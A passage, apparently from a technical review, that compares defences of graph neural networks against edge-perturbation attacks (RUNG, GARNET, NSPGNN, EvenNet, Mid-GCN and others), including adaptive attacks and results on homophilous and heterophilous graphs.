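| RUNG-$\ell_1$ | 84.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 14.0% |
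| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the diagnosis, because the two models differ only in their penalty. Their accuracy is equal without an attack but differs by 55 points at the largest budget. The result for TWIRLS-T suggests that thresholding helps in other models too. The standard deviations are often around ten points, so the small differences at 20% mean little.

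RUNG's accuracy stays almost flat as the attack budget grows, at about the level of the MLP and slightly below it at budgets of 100% and above. On Citeseer, RUNG scored 61.3% at the 200% budget, and the MLP scored 69.3%. The absolute penalty did better than RUNG on Citeseer at small budgets, with 73.3% against 69.3% at the 50% budget. RUNG therefore prevents the collapse in accuracy that other defences suffer, but under a heavy targeted attack an MLP, which ignores the edges, does at least as well.

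The untargeted attack on Cora-ML gave a similar picture with smaller gaps.

| Model | Clean | 10% of edges | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GCN | 85.0% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 48.4% |
| RobustGCN | 85.7% | 69.1% | 59.8% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 58.1% |
| RUNG-$\ell_1$ | 85.8% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 59.8% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 75.7% | 71.8% | 65.1% |

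At a 10% budget, RUNG and the Soft Median perform equally well. RUNG's advantage appears at larger budgets, as expected if the bias builds up edge by edge. At 40%, RUNG only matches the MLP. The new penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the absolute penalty, both here and on Citeseer.

Adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs, raised RUNG's accuracy at the 40% budget to 69.1%, above the MLP's. Lowering the threshold $\gamma$ also helped. The reported results use $\gamma = 3$ throughout, but the best value for budgets of 20% to 40% was near 0.5, which kept RUNG's accuracy above 70% even when the attacker altered more than half of the edges. However, a small threshold lowers clean accuracy, so a user would have to know the likely size of the attack to choose well.

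Both tables omit ElasticGNN because Hou and colleagues had no adaptive attack for it. They tested it only with attacks computed on other models. Under an untargeted attack of this kind that altered 40% of Cora-ML's edges, ElasticGNN scored 63.6%, the Soft Median 60.4% and RUNG 77.9%. On Citeseer, ElasticGNN fell from 75.2% to 53.4%, while RUNG fell only from 74.3% to 74.1%. In the adaptive tests, the closest substitute for ElasticGNN is RUNG-$\ell_1$, which has the same $\ell_{21}$ penalty.

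An adaptive attack can also fail because it is badly optimised, which would make the defence look better than it is. PGD follows gradients, which are almost zero for an edge with zero weight. As a check, Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG with edges optimised against each of the other models, and all these attacks were weaker than the adaptive one. This makes an obvious failure of the adaptive attack unlikely, although a stronger attack designed around the threshold might still exist.

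Other tests gave the same ranking at large budgets:

- When PGD poisoned Citeseer by altering 40% of the edges before training, RUNG reached 69.7%, RUNG-$\ell_1$ 53.9% and the GCN 37.9%.
- On ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD altered 10% of the edges and lowered RUNG's accuracy from 70.2% to 61.2%. The Soft Median fell from 71.2% to 50.1%.
- In an attack that added 100 new nodes to Citeseer, with up to 200 edges each, RUNG fell from 75.7% to 51.1% and the Soft Median from 74.8% to 38.9%.

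RUNG lost nearly 25 points in the last test, by far its largest loss on Citeseer in an untargeted attack. An attacker who creates nodes can also choose their features and so place them within the threshold.

### What happens on a heterophilous graph

A large difference between linked nodes is evidence of an attack only if genuine neighbours are mostly alike. Hou and colleagues tested RUNG only on citation graphs, so their experiments don't show how it behaves when most genuine neighbours differ.

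If all of a node's neighbours differ from it by more than the threshold, their weights are all zero and the layer formula reduces to $F_i = F_i^{(0)}$, the MLP's prediction. In the previous section's example graph, one class starts at 0, the other at 10, and every node has four neighbours of the other class. ElasticGNN pulled the classes to 4 and 6, while RUNG with $\gamma = 2$ leaves them at 0 and 10.

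This protection depends on the MLP already separating the classes. If it gives them the values 4.5 and 5.5, the difference is below the threshold, and the four edges at each node pull both classes to 5.

Falling back to the MLP can raise or lower accuracy. Choi and colleagues compared an MLP with a GCN on three graphs where only 22% or 23% of edges join nodes of the same class. On Actor, a graph of actors who appear together, the MLP scored 27.9% and the GCN 20.4%, so a defence that ignores the edges would do better than one that averages over them. But the GCN was ahead on Chameleon, by 49.9% to 41.7%, and on Squirrel, by 32.0% to 26.7%. The edges in those two graphs carry useful information, and RUNG would discard much of it along with the attacker's edges. Choi and colleagues did not include RUNG in this comparison, though they used it as a baseline when they attacked Cora.

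## Defences that do not assume similar neighbours

Unlike RUNG, some defences keep using genuine edges between nodes that differ. The simplest just keeps each node's own representation separate from the average over its neighbours. Others check edges using the overall structure of the graph or whole neighbourhoods, instead of comparing the two nodes that each edge connects. A third group filters the graph so that direct neighbours have little influence.

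### Separating a node from its neighbours

A GCN averages a node's representation with those of its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues studied networks that apply one function to the node's own representation and another to its neighbours', then combine the results. This design comes from work on heterophilous graphs, where averaging a node with neighbours of other classes blurs its representation. It might also help against attacks, because an attacker who only changes edges can't alter the node's own features.

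Several existing networks fit this pattern. GraphSAGE, in its version with a mean, computes

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\left[\,h_i^{(l)},\ \text{mean}_{j \in N(i)}\, h_j^{(l)}\,\right] W^{(l)}\right),$$

where the square brackets join two lists end to end. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ has separate entries for the node and for its neighbours, so training can decide how much each should count. H2GCN first embeds each node from its features alone, and joins that embedding to the aggregates from all later layers before it classifies the node. APPNP adds the node's own prediction back in at every smoothing step. GPRGNN learns one weight for the node's own prediction and another for the average at each number of steps.

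In the running example, the target and its four genuine neighbours have the value 0, and $k$ attacking neighbours have the value 10. The mean of the neighbours alone is $10k/(4+k)$. If the network gives the node itself a fixed weight of one half, the aggregate is $5k/(4+k)$, which is 1.00 for one attacker and 2.14 for three. If the classifier assigns values above 3 to the other class, the attacker needs seven false edges, compared with three against the plain mean of the node and its neighbours.

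A fixed weight can also do harm. Suppose a graph has two classes with the values 0 and 10, and every edge joins nodes of different classes. With a weight of one half, every node gets the value 5, so the classes become identical. GraphSAGE would keep the pair $(0, 10)$ for one class and $(10, 0)$ for the other, which a classifier can easily tell apart.

### Theorem 3 and its condition

Zhu and colleagues prove that extra weight on the node itself reduces the harm of an attack, in the same simplified setting as their theorems on how attacks change homophily. They compare two linear layers. One takes the plain mean over the node and its neighbours. The other computes

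$$f(A, X; \alpha) = \left((1-\alpha)\bar A + \alpha I\right) X W,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the node itself and $\bar A$ here averages over the neighbours only. Theorem 3 states that if $h > 1/C$ and $\alpha > 1/(1+d_a)$, any single edge change that harms the target increases the attack loss by less in this layer than in the plain mean.

Here $d_a$ is the degree of the gambit, the node at the other end of the changed edge. A plain mean gives a node with $d$ neighbours a weight of $1/(1+d)$ on itself. When the target and the gambit have the same degree, the condition therefore just requires the layer to give the target more weight on itself than a plain mean does.

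The proof also gives the size of the harm. For an added edge to a node of another class, the increase in the loss rearranges to

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d_a\,(Cs-1)}, \qquad s = h + \alpha(1-h),$$

where $s$ is the share of the total weight that falls on the target's own class before the attack. Take seven classes, $h = 0.8$ and four neighbours. The plain mean has $\alpha = 0.2$, and one false edge raises the loss by 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the rise is 0.14, and with $\alpha = 0.8$ it is 0.05. The loss starts at $-1$, so at these rates the attacker would need five, eight and twenty false edges to change the prediction.

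With $\alpha = 1$ the layer ignores the edges and becomes an MLP, so they can do no harm. This choice is always best in the theorem's setting, where the features identify every node's class exactly. Real features are less informative, so in practice a network has to balance protection against the accuracy that neighbours provide.

The theorem covers only graphs with homophily above chance, but its proof also shows that, below chance, extra weight on the node itself still reduces the harm if nodes have fewer than $(C-1)/(1-hC)$ neighbours. For Snap Patents, with five classes and $h = 0.134$, this limit is about 12. The average node in the sample has about five neighbours, so most nodes there should also benefit. For nodes above the limit, the harmful changes are those that raise homophily, and a node is safer with less weight on itself.

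### The comparison on five graphs

Zhu and colleagues then tested models on real networks, using three homophilous citation graphs plus FB100 and Snap Patents. They used Nettack to poison each graph around 60 random nodes, with a budget equal to each node's degree, and repeated this three times. Unlike many studies, they didn't restrict the targets to nodes that a GCN had classified correctly, a restriction that would have favoured the GCN. Some models combined the separate design with GNN-SVD's low-rank graph. The table shows accuracy on the targets after the attack.

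| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 64.4% | 70.6% | 57.8% | 30.0% |
| GCN | 18.3% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| GNNGuard | 58.3% | 59.4% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| GNN-SVD | 53.3% | 28.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.9% | 16.7% |
| H2GCN | 38.9% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 12.8% |
| APPNP | 58.3% | 56.1% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| GraphSAGE, low-rank graph | 71.7% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
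| H2GCN, low-rank graph | 70.0% | 65.0% | 59.4% | 28.9% |

The separate design helps on every graph. On Cora, GraphSAGE roughly doubled the GCN's accuracy under attack, with almost the same accuracy on the clean graph (82.2% against 82.8%). On its own, the design still leaves most targets misclassified, but it works much better with a low-rank graph. On Citeseer, neither GraphSAGE nor GNN-SVD reached 32%, but the two combined reached 67.8%.

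GNNGuard's result on FB100 is the clearest failure of a similarity test. GNNGuard scored 67.2% on the clean graph, the best in the comparison, but misclassified almost every target after the attack. The attack budget partly explains the size of the drop, since the average node in FB100 has about 77 neighbours and the attacker could change that many edges. GraphSAGE with a low-rank graph scored 60.0% before and after the attack.

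The MLP was hard to beat under Nettack. No graph neural network matched it on Citeseer or Snap Patents. The best one beat it by about two points on FB100, little more than one node in 60, and H2GCN with a low-rank graph tied with it at 86.1% on Pubmed. The edges clearly remained useful after the attack only on Cora.

The models did better under Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges. The best model on Cora was CPGNN, which has the separate design and also learns how often each class links to each other class. It scored 74.6%, against 64.6% for the MLP and 32.0% for the GCN. GNNGuard reached 74.2%, and it kept 60.9% on FB100, so its collapse there was specific to the targeted attack. On Snap Patents, APPNP reached 27.8% and the MLP 26.3%, both poor scores for a five-class dataset.

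When the attacker altered the graph only after training, Metattack lowered most models' accuracy by less than two points, and none of the defences showed a clear benefit. Under Nettack, the models ranked similarly whether the attacker altered the graph before or after training. Both attacks chose their edges to fool an undefended GCN.

### Certified results

Certificates do not depend on particular attacks. Zhu and colleagues computed accumulated certificates by randomised smoothing, as Geisler and colleagues had done for the Soft Medoid. The table shows the average number of added edges that a node provably withstands, computed with random copies of the graph that only gain edges.

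| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| GAT | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| H2GCN | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| APPNP | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

All the networks with a separate design beat the GCN in certified robustness on Cora, with APPNP far ahead of the others. APPNP also had the lowest accuracy on Cora, 72.3% compared with 82.0% for GAT. Both results are to be expected from a model that relies mostly on each node's own features. On Snap Patents, the certificates are weak evidence of usefulness, because every model classified only about 27% of nodes correctly.

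### GARNET: rebuilding the graph from its spectrum

The low-rank graph that helped GraphSAGE so much relies on a property of the attacks, not on similarity between neighbours. The adjacency matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value is the strength of one pattern. Nettack and Metattack mostly increase the smallest singular values and hardly change the largest. GNN-SVD therefore keeps only the strongest patterns, typically about 50.

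Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *GARNET* that keeping only the strongest patterns also removes much of the genuine graph. On clean Cora, GNN-SVD became more accurate as it kept more patterns. GNN-SVD also outputs a dense matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes, and it ran out of memory on Pubmed with GPRGNN as the classifier. GARNET instead uses the strongest patterns as evidence for rebuilding a sparse graph.

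It starts from the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - P$, where $P = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ is the GCN's averaging matrix without the added self-edges. Each eigenvector of $L$ assigns one number to every node, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 2, is its frequency. Low frequencies correspond to patterns that are smooth across edges, and high frequencies to patterns in which linked nodes differ (Gong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily*).

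GARNET takes the $r$ lowest eigenvalues, with $r$ around 50, and describes node $i$ by the list

$$V_i = \left(\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r(i)\right),$$

where $v_1(i)$ is the number that the first eigenvector assigns to node $i$. It then links every node to its nearest neighbours in this description, for example the 50 nearest. Deng and colleagues justify this step with a theorem: if $\lambda_r \le 1$, the squared distances $\|V_i - V_j\|^2$ add up to at most $r/4$ over all the edges of a graph, however large the graph is. Genuine edges therefore mostly join nodes with similar descriptions, and the new graph is likely to contain them.

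The new graph also contains many edges that never existed. To remove the least useful, GARNET treats the descriptions as samples from a Gaussian distribution whose structure is an unknown graph, and asks which edges make the samples most likely. This leads to a score for each edge,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|U_i - U_j\|^2}{\|V_i - V_j\|^2},$$

where $U$ is a similar description computed from the new graph. A high score means that two nodes belong close together according to the original graph but are still far apart in the new one, so the edge between them matters. GARNET deletes the edges with low scores and trains an ordinary network on the rest. In the paper's tests, this pruning added about two points of accuracy.

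GARNET thus replaces homophily with the assumption that an attack leaves the low-frequency part of the spectrum almost intact. It would still have trouble with some heterophilous graphs. For example, in a two-class graph where every edge joins different classes, the eigenvector that separates the classes has the highest possible eigenvalue, 2, and GARNET's description of the graph leaves it out. Chameleon and Squirrel are not graphs of this kind, since their homophily is close to chance.

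Deng and colleagues tested these two graphs with GPRGNN as the classifier. The table shows accuracy before and after Metattack poisoned 20% of the edges.

| Defence | Chameleon, clean | Chameleon, attacked | Squirrel, clean | Squirrel, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 53.2% | 39.5% | 35.2% |
| GNN-SVD | 47.3% | 45.1% | 31.4% | 23.9% |
| GNNGuard | 58.0% | 49.9% | 37.5% | 32.7% |
| GARNET | 61.1% | 60.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |

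GNN-SVD and GNNGuard were worse than no defence, with or without an attack. GARNET lost little accuracy under attack and, on Squirrel, improved on the undefended network even on the clean graph. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 10.23 points, which is the gain over GNNGuard on Squirrel under Nettack. The gain over the undefended GPRGNN was 4.2 points.

LowBlow, an attack from the GNN-SVD paper, targets the spectrum itself by changing the large singular values, which also visibly alters the nodes' degrees. On Cora with a 20% budget, it lowered GNN-SVD's accuracy to 26.0%, far below the undefended GPRGNN at 74.8%. GARNET reached 77.7%, compared with its 81.3% under Metattack. Deng and colleagues credit GARNET's nearest-neighbour graph, which depends less on the exact spectrum. They did not optimise an attack against GARNET itself, because an attacker can't take gradients through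 the choice of nearest neighbours.

GARNET also runs on large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, an attack related to PR-BCD with a budget of 50% of the edges lowered the accuracy of a GCN from 70.7% to 39.1% and that of the Soft Median with diffusion from 69.8% to 40.1%. GARNET's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 60.9%, and it took 40 minutes in total. This graph is homophilous, so the result doesn't show how well GARNET works under heterophily.

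### NSPGNN: linking nodes with similar neighbourhoods

Zhu and Ai found that false edges on Chameleon stand out by the features of the connected nodes' neighbours but not by the nodes' own features. Their defence, NSPGNN, builds on this finding and passes no messages along the original edges, rather than deleting suspicious ones.

For each of the neighbourhood sums $AX$ (one step) and $A^2X$ (two steps), it links every node to the nodes with the most similar sums, which gives two "positive" graphs. It also links every node to the nodes with the least similar sums, which gives two "negative" graphs. A small network then decides, for each node, how to mix the one-step and two-step versions, and each layer computes

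$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(H^{(l-1)}W_s + \hat A^{p} H^{(l-1)}W_o + (I - \hat A^{n})H^{(l-1)}W_d\right).$$

The first term is the node's own representation with separate weights, as in GraphSAGE. The second averages over the mixed positive graph $\hat A^p$ and makes nodes with similar neighbourhoods more alike. The third subtracts the average over the mixed negative graph $\hat A^n$, which pushes nodes with very different neighbourhoods apart.

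NSPGNN assumes that nodes with similar neighbourhoods share a class. A class can have any mixture of neighbours, as long as its members have roughly the same mixture. NSPGNN builds a new graph, and nodes linked in it need not have been linked in the original one.

Zhu and Ai poisoned Chameleon and Squirrel with Metattack and MinMax, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside PGD. The table shows the results for a budget of 20% of the edges.

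| Model | Chameleon, clean | Metattack | MinMax | Squirrel, clean | Metattack | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN | 71.0% | 54.2% | 39.7% | 51.3% | 31.3% | 31.1% |
| H2GCN | 61.7% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| GARNET | 67.7% | 55.1% | 48.9% | 47.8% | 38.1% | 33.5% |
| NSPGNN | 73.8% | 63.5% | 51.3% | 62.2% | 51.2% | 42.3% |

NSPGNN is clearly ahead, by a large margin on Squirrel. Part of the gap exists without any attack, so the method is a better classifier for these graphs as well as a defence. It still loses 20 points on Squirrel under MinMax. On a third heterophilous graph, Crocodile, its lead over GARNET shrank as the attack budget grew, and at 25% GARNET was ahead by 60.8% to 59.4%. Most of NSPGNN's benefit comes from the positive graphs. Removing the negative ones lowered its accuracy on Squirrel under Metattack by only 1.2 points.

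Under the same attack and budget on Squirrel, GARNET lost 1.5 points of accuracy in its own paper, by Deng and colleagues, but 9.7 points in tests by Zhu and Ai. The two studies obtained different accuracies even on the clean graph, so their set-ups differ, but a defence whose loss varies this much between laboratories needs independent testing.

### EvenNet: counting only even numbers of steps

The remaining methods keep the original edges and change how the network combines nodes at different distances. *EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness of GPRGNN and similar networks, which learn whether neighbours tend to be alike or different. If an attack changes this tendency around the training nodes but not around the test nodes, what the network learns does not hold for the test nodes. After Metattack altered 20% of the edges in Cora, $h$ was 0.42 in the training part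 of the graph and 0.70 in the test part.

They borrow an idea from the theory of friendships and enmities, that the friend of a friend and the enemy of an enemy are both friends. Suppose there are two classes, and each step of a random walk stays in the same class with probability $h$. After two steps, the walk is in its starting class with probability

$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 = 2\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2},$$

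which is never below one half. It is 0.68 for $h = 0.8$ and also for $h = 0.2$. EvenNet therefore uses only even numbers of steps:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor} w_k P^{2k}\, t(X).$$

Here $t$ is an MLP, the weights $w_k$ are learned, and $K$ was 10 in the poisoning tests. The $k = 0$ term is the node's own prediction, so EvenNet also has the separate design.

Instead of homophily, the method assumes that nodes two steps away share a node's class more often than chance. For classes of equal size that link to each other evenly, Lei and colleagues prove that this holds at any $h$ except chance level. But the method is weak near that level. An attack that lowers $h$ from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the two-step probability from 0.68 to 0.52, which leaves almost no information about the node's class. A stronger attack that lowered $h$ to 0.2 would restore that information. Lei and colleagues saw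 such a rebound when they used DICE to make the test graph extremely heterophilous.

Skipping direct neighbours doesn't remove a false neighbour's influence either. In the running example, if the attacking nodes' other neighbours also have the value 10, a two-step walk that starts along a false edge usually ends at a node with that value, so the two-step average is about as bad as the one-step average. The experiments in *EvenNet* include only untargeted attacks, so they don't test this case.

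EvenNet works very well when the tendency of neighbours to share a label reverses completely between training and testing. Lei and colleagues trained on a synthetic two-class graph with $h = 0.92$ and tested on one with $h = 0.08$. GPRGNN scored 53.5%, close to guessing, and EvenNet scored 94.6%. Ordinary poisoning changes homophily much less, and EvenNet's advantage over GPRGNN and GNNGuard is then small. With 20% of Cora's edges altered by Metattack, EvenNet reached 77.7%, GPRGNN 76.3%, GNNGuard 76.0% and RobustGCN 60.4%.

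The gains were also small on heterophilous graphs. Under a MinMax attack with a 20% budget, EvenNet scored 52.9% on Chameleon and 33.2% on Squirrel, compared with 48.8% and 30.3% for an MLP. Without an attack, EvenNet had beaten the MLP by 19.5 points on Chameleon and 17.5 on Squirrel, so the attack removed most of the advantage EvenNet gained from the edges. An efficient version of GNNGuard scored below the MLP on both graphs.

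### Mid-GCN: keeping the middle frequencies

In terms of frequencies, a GCN keeps the low ones, and EvenNet, as Lei and colleagues describe it, keeps both ends of the spectrum and suppresses the middle. Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, recommend the opposite. Their model, Mid-GCN, computes

$$Z = (\alpha I - P)(I + P)XW,$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter multiplies a pattern of frequency $\lambda$ by $\lambda(2-\lambda)$. This is 1 in the middle of the spectrum, at $\lambda = 1$, and 0 at both ends.

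With $\alpha = 1$, Mid-GCN's product is $I - P^2$, which is EvenNet's formula with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = -1$. Both methods then use the node itself and the nodes two steps away but leave out direct neighbours. Mid-GCN subtracts the nodes two steps away, whereas EvenNet usually adds them.

Huang and colleagues chose the middle frequencies because attacks disturb them least. If $\mu = 1 - \lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $P$ with eigenvector $x$, adding an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ changes it by approximately

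$$2x_u x_v - \mu\left(x_u^2 + x_v^2\right).$$

In the middle of the spectrum, $\mu$ is near zero, so the second part almost vanishes. The Mid-GCN paper proves that the expected change is smaller there than at either end, and its measurements on Cora and Citeseer under Metattack agree. The proof covers only stability, not how well the middle frequencies separate classes, and on a homophilous graph the low frequencies carry most of the class information. The evidence for Mid-GCN's accuracy therefore has to come from experiments.

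Mid-GCN's results on homophilous graphs are strong. With 25% of Cora's edges altered by Metattack, it scored 72.9%, compared with 47.5% for the GCN and 69.7% for Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaned graph together with the classifier. Some of the baselines look weak, though. With 20% of edges altered, GPRGNN scored 61.8% in these tests, but 74.3% in those of Deng and colleagues and 76.3% in those of Lei and colleagues. The last figure is about the same as Mid-GCN's 76.6% at that level.

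The only heterophilous graph in the study is Film, also called Actor. Mid-GCN scored 34.3% on the clean graph and 33.2% after Metattack altered 25% of the edges, while the GCN went from 27.8% to 25.4%. The comparison does not include an MLP, but Lei and colleagues found that an MLP beat a GCN on this graph by seven points, and that none of the seven graph networks they tested beat the MLP by more than half a point. Mid-GCN's lead of 6.5 points over the GCN on clean Film may therefore come from the node's own features, which its filter keeps, rather than from the middle frequencies.

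## Attacks designed against the defences

Almost all the attacks in the earlier sections used edge changes selected to fool an undefended GCN. These attacks may miss weaknesses that a defence has but a GCN lacks, which can make the defence look much stronger than it is. RUNG was an exception because Hou and colleagues attacked it directly.

In the running example, GNNGuard withstood five attacking neighbours that each shared one word with the target, while the genuine neighbours shared three. An attacker who optimises against a GCN has no reason to prefer nodes with more words in common, but one who knows about GNNGuard would look for nodes of the other class that share three words with the target. GNNGuard gives these the same weight as the genuine neighbours, so it computes the plain mean, and three false edges are enough to defeat it instead of six.

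### Seven defences out of 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much attacks designed against a specific defence matter in practice. They collected 49 defences from major journals and conferences and grouped them by whether they change the graph, the training or the network's architecture. Before running any experiments, they chose one defence from most groups, usually the most cited one with public code.

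| Group | Defence attacked |
|---|---|
| Cleans the graph before training | GCN-Jaccard and GNN-SVD |
| Learns a cleaner graph during training | Pro-GNN |
| Changes the training | GRAND |
| Weights edges by a rule | GNNGuard |
| Weights edges using probability distributions | RobustGCN |
| Uses a robust aggregate | Soft Median with graph diffusion |

GRAND randomly blanks out the features of some nodes, averages features over several steps of neighbours, and trains an MLP to make consistent predictions from the results. ElasticGNN was placed in the same group as GNNGuard but was not attacked.

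The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and five random splits. Both graphs are strongly homophilous, so the results can't be assumed to hold for heterophilous ones. The study covered poisoning and evasion, each with targeted and untargeted attacks. Untargeted attackers could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attackers could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. Each split had 120 targets, which ranged from nodes with one neighbour to nodes with 25.

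Several defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned every model, including the GCN, to be more robust without losing clean accuracy. At each budget they ran several attacks and counted only the most harmful. One of these, Meta-PGD, applies PGD to gradients taken through the whole training run. Another tries every possible edge change around a target and keeps the most harmful one.

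### Measuring robustness across budgets

A single budget can flatter one defence and penalise another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues compared areas under the curve of accuracy against budget. For untargeted attacks they used

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right) db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an MLP. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the model becomes no better than the MLP.

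Suppose the MLP has 65% accuracy. If a model starts at 85% and falls in a straight line to 65% at a budget of 5%, the area between its accuracy curve and the MLP's accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 5 = 50$. If a second model starts at 83% and falls in a straight line to 65% at a budget of 10%, the area is 90, so it counts as more robust despite its lower clean accuracy. The published figures are scaled so that an MLP scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. For targeted attacks, the measure is the whole area under the curve, because almost every target is misclassified before the budget runs out.

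### Optimising through the weighting step

PGD and similar attacks calculate how much the loss would change if an edge became slightly stronger or weaker. In an adaptive attack, this calculation includes the weights the defence gives to edges. The attacker therefore favours edges that mislead the model and keep a high weight.

Thresholds make gradient-based attacks harder because, as with RUNG, an edge with zero weight gives the attack no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed or smoothed these thresholds during the search, then tested the edges they found on the intact defence.

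The attack on RobustGCN could use ordinary gradients because the model's weight $\exp(-\gamma\sigma)$ is a smooth function. The only change was to enlarge a small constant that keeps the calculation stable when the attack differentiates through training.

Attacking GNNGuard took slightly more work. Its released code switches off the learned pruning step and uses a fixed rule to drop edges with cosine similarity below 0.1. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that these edges still had gradients. The Soft Median measures distances only to existing neighbours, which leaves potential new neighbours without a gradient, so during the search they measured the distance to every node in the graph. They also skipped the filtering step in the diffusion and started the search from edges that already worked against a GCN.

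Restricting Nettack to edges that the filter would keep was enough to attack GCN-Jaccard. The first working attack took about half an hour to develop, compared with three days for GNN-SVD.

### What the attacks did

The table shows the RAUC on Cora-ML under untargeted attacks. For each setting, it compares edges optimised against the GCN with edges optimised against the defence itself.

| Model | Poisoning, edges chosen against GCN | Poisoning, against the model itself | Evasion, edges chosen against GCN | Evasion, against the model itself |
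|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| RobustGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Every defence beats the GCN in both settings when the edges are chosen to attack a GCN, but most of that lead disappears when they are chosen to attack the defence itself. When Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced attacks computed on a GCN with adaptive ones, the area fell by 40% on average over all settings on Cora-ML, and the results on Citeseer were similar. They conclude that the original papers overstated robustness by roughly 40%, though they compared against their own rerun of the usual kind of test, which was already stronger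 than most, and not against the published numbers.

GNNGuard lost about three-fifths of its area in both settings, more than the other two aggregation defences, and ended below the GCN. It had far outperformed the GCN in Zhang and Zitnik's tests with Nettack. The edges that succeeded against GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, as in the running example. Attacks on GCN-Jaccard also joined nodes with words in common, but their edges connected different classes as often as those used against a GCN. Sharing a word is therefore poor evidence that two nodes share a class when an attacker can choose the pair.

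RobustGCN scored about the same as the GCN, at 0.22 against 0.21 for evasion and 0.11 against 0.12 for poisoning, although it had beaten the GCN in every targeted test in the 2019 paper. Its variance weights also barely changed which edges were most effective to alter. The nodes at the ends of the altered edges had an average degree of 1.87, compared with 1.98 in attacks on the GCN, and in both cases only about one change in a thousand was a deletion. This would be expected if the variances differ little between genuine and false neighbours.

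The Soft Median kept an advantage over the GCN under evasion (0.29 against 0.21) but not under poisoning. Geisler and colleagues had already attacked it directly, which may be why its published results held up better. GRAND also kept an advantage in some settings, mainly on Citeseer, but both advantages were smaller than the original papers reported.

In targeted attacks on the Soft Median, 17% of the changes were deletions, compared with 2% for the GCN. The running example suggests a reason. An attacker with three changes can move the plain mean to 3.75 by adding three false neighbours, but only to 3.33 by adding two and deleting a genuine one. A median, however, depends on which side has the majority, and deleting a genuine neighbour brings the attacker as close to a majority as adding a false one.

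GNN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when only 2% of the edges were changed. The effective edges joined nodes of very high degree, and the low-rank approximation preserves such edges. This weakens the results for GraphSAGE and H2GCN on a low-rank graph, because Zhu and colleagues tested those combinations only with attacks computed on a GCN.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so a better attack could lower any figure in the table. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on GCNs and far less time on attacks against each defence. The GCN's figure is therefore probably the closest to its true robustness, and the comparison may still be biased towards the defences.

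### How much the attacker knows

One objection to these attacks is that they assume the attacker knows too much. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker full white-box access, and acknowledge that a real adversary is unlikely to have it. Ngo and colleagues call such access a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and their benchmark mostly uses gray-box attackers and leaves out attacks built around each defence's mechanism.

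A test with edges chosen against a GCN estimates the damage from an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. It gives little evidence about an attacker who does, since a defence can pass simply because nobody has yet looked for its weak point. An adaptive test is closer to the worst case. A model that survives one is unlikely to fail against weaker attackers, but a real attacker may not know enough to exploit a model that fails.

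Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the edges optimised against each model to all the others, which helps to show how much an attacker needs to know about the defence. For poisoning, edges optimised against Pro-GNN lowered GNNGuard's RAUC to 0.15 and the Soft Median's to 0.12, while edges optimised directly against those defences lowered them to 0.10 and 0.12. An attacker who chose a better surrogate than a GCN could therefore do most of the damage without knowing which defence was in use. Knowing the defence mattered much more for evasion, where no transferred attack lowered GNNGuard below 0.36 or the Soft Median below 0.40, compared with 0.15 and 0.29 for the direct attacks.

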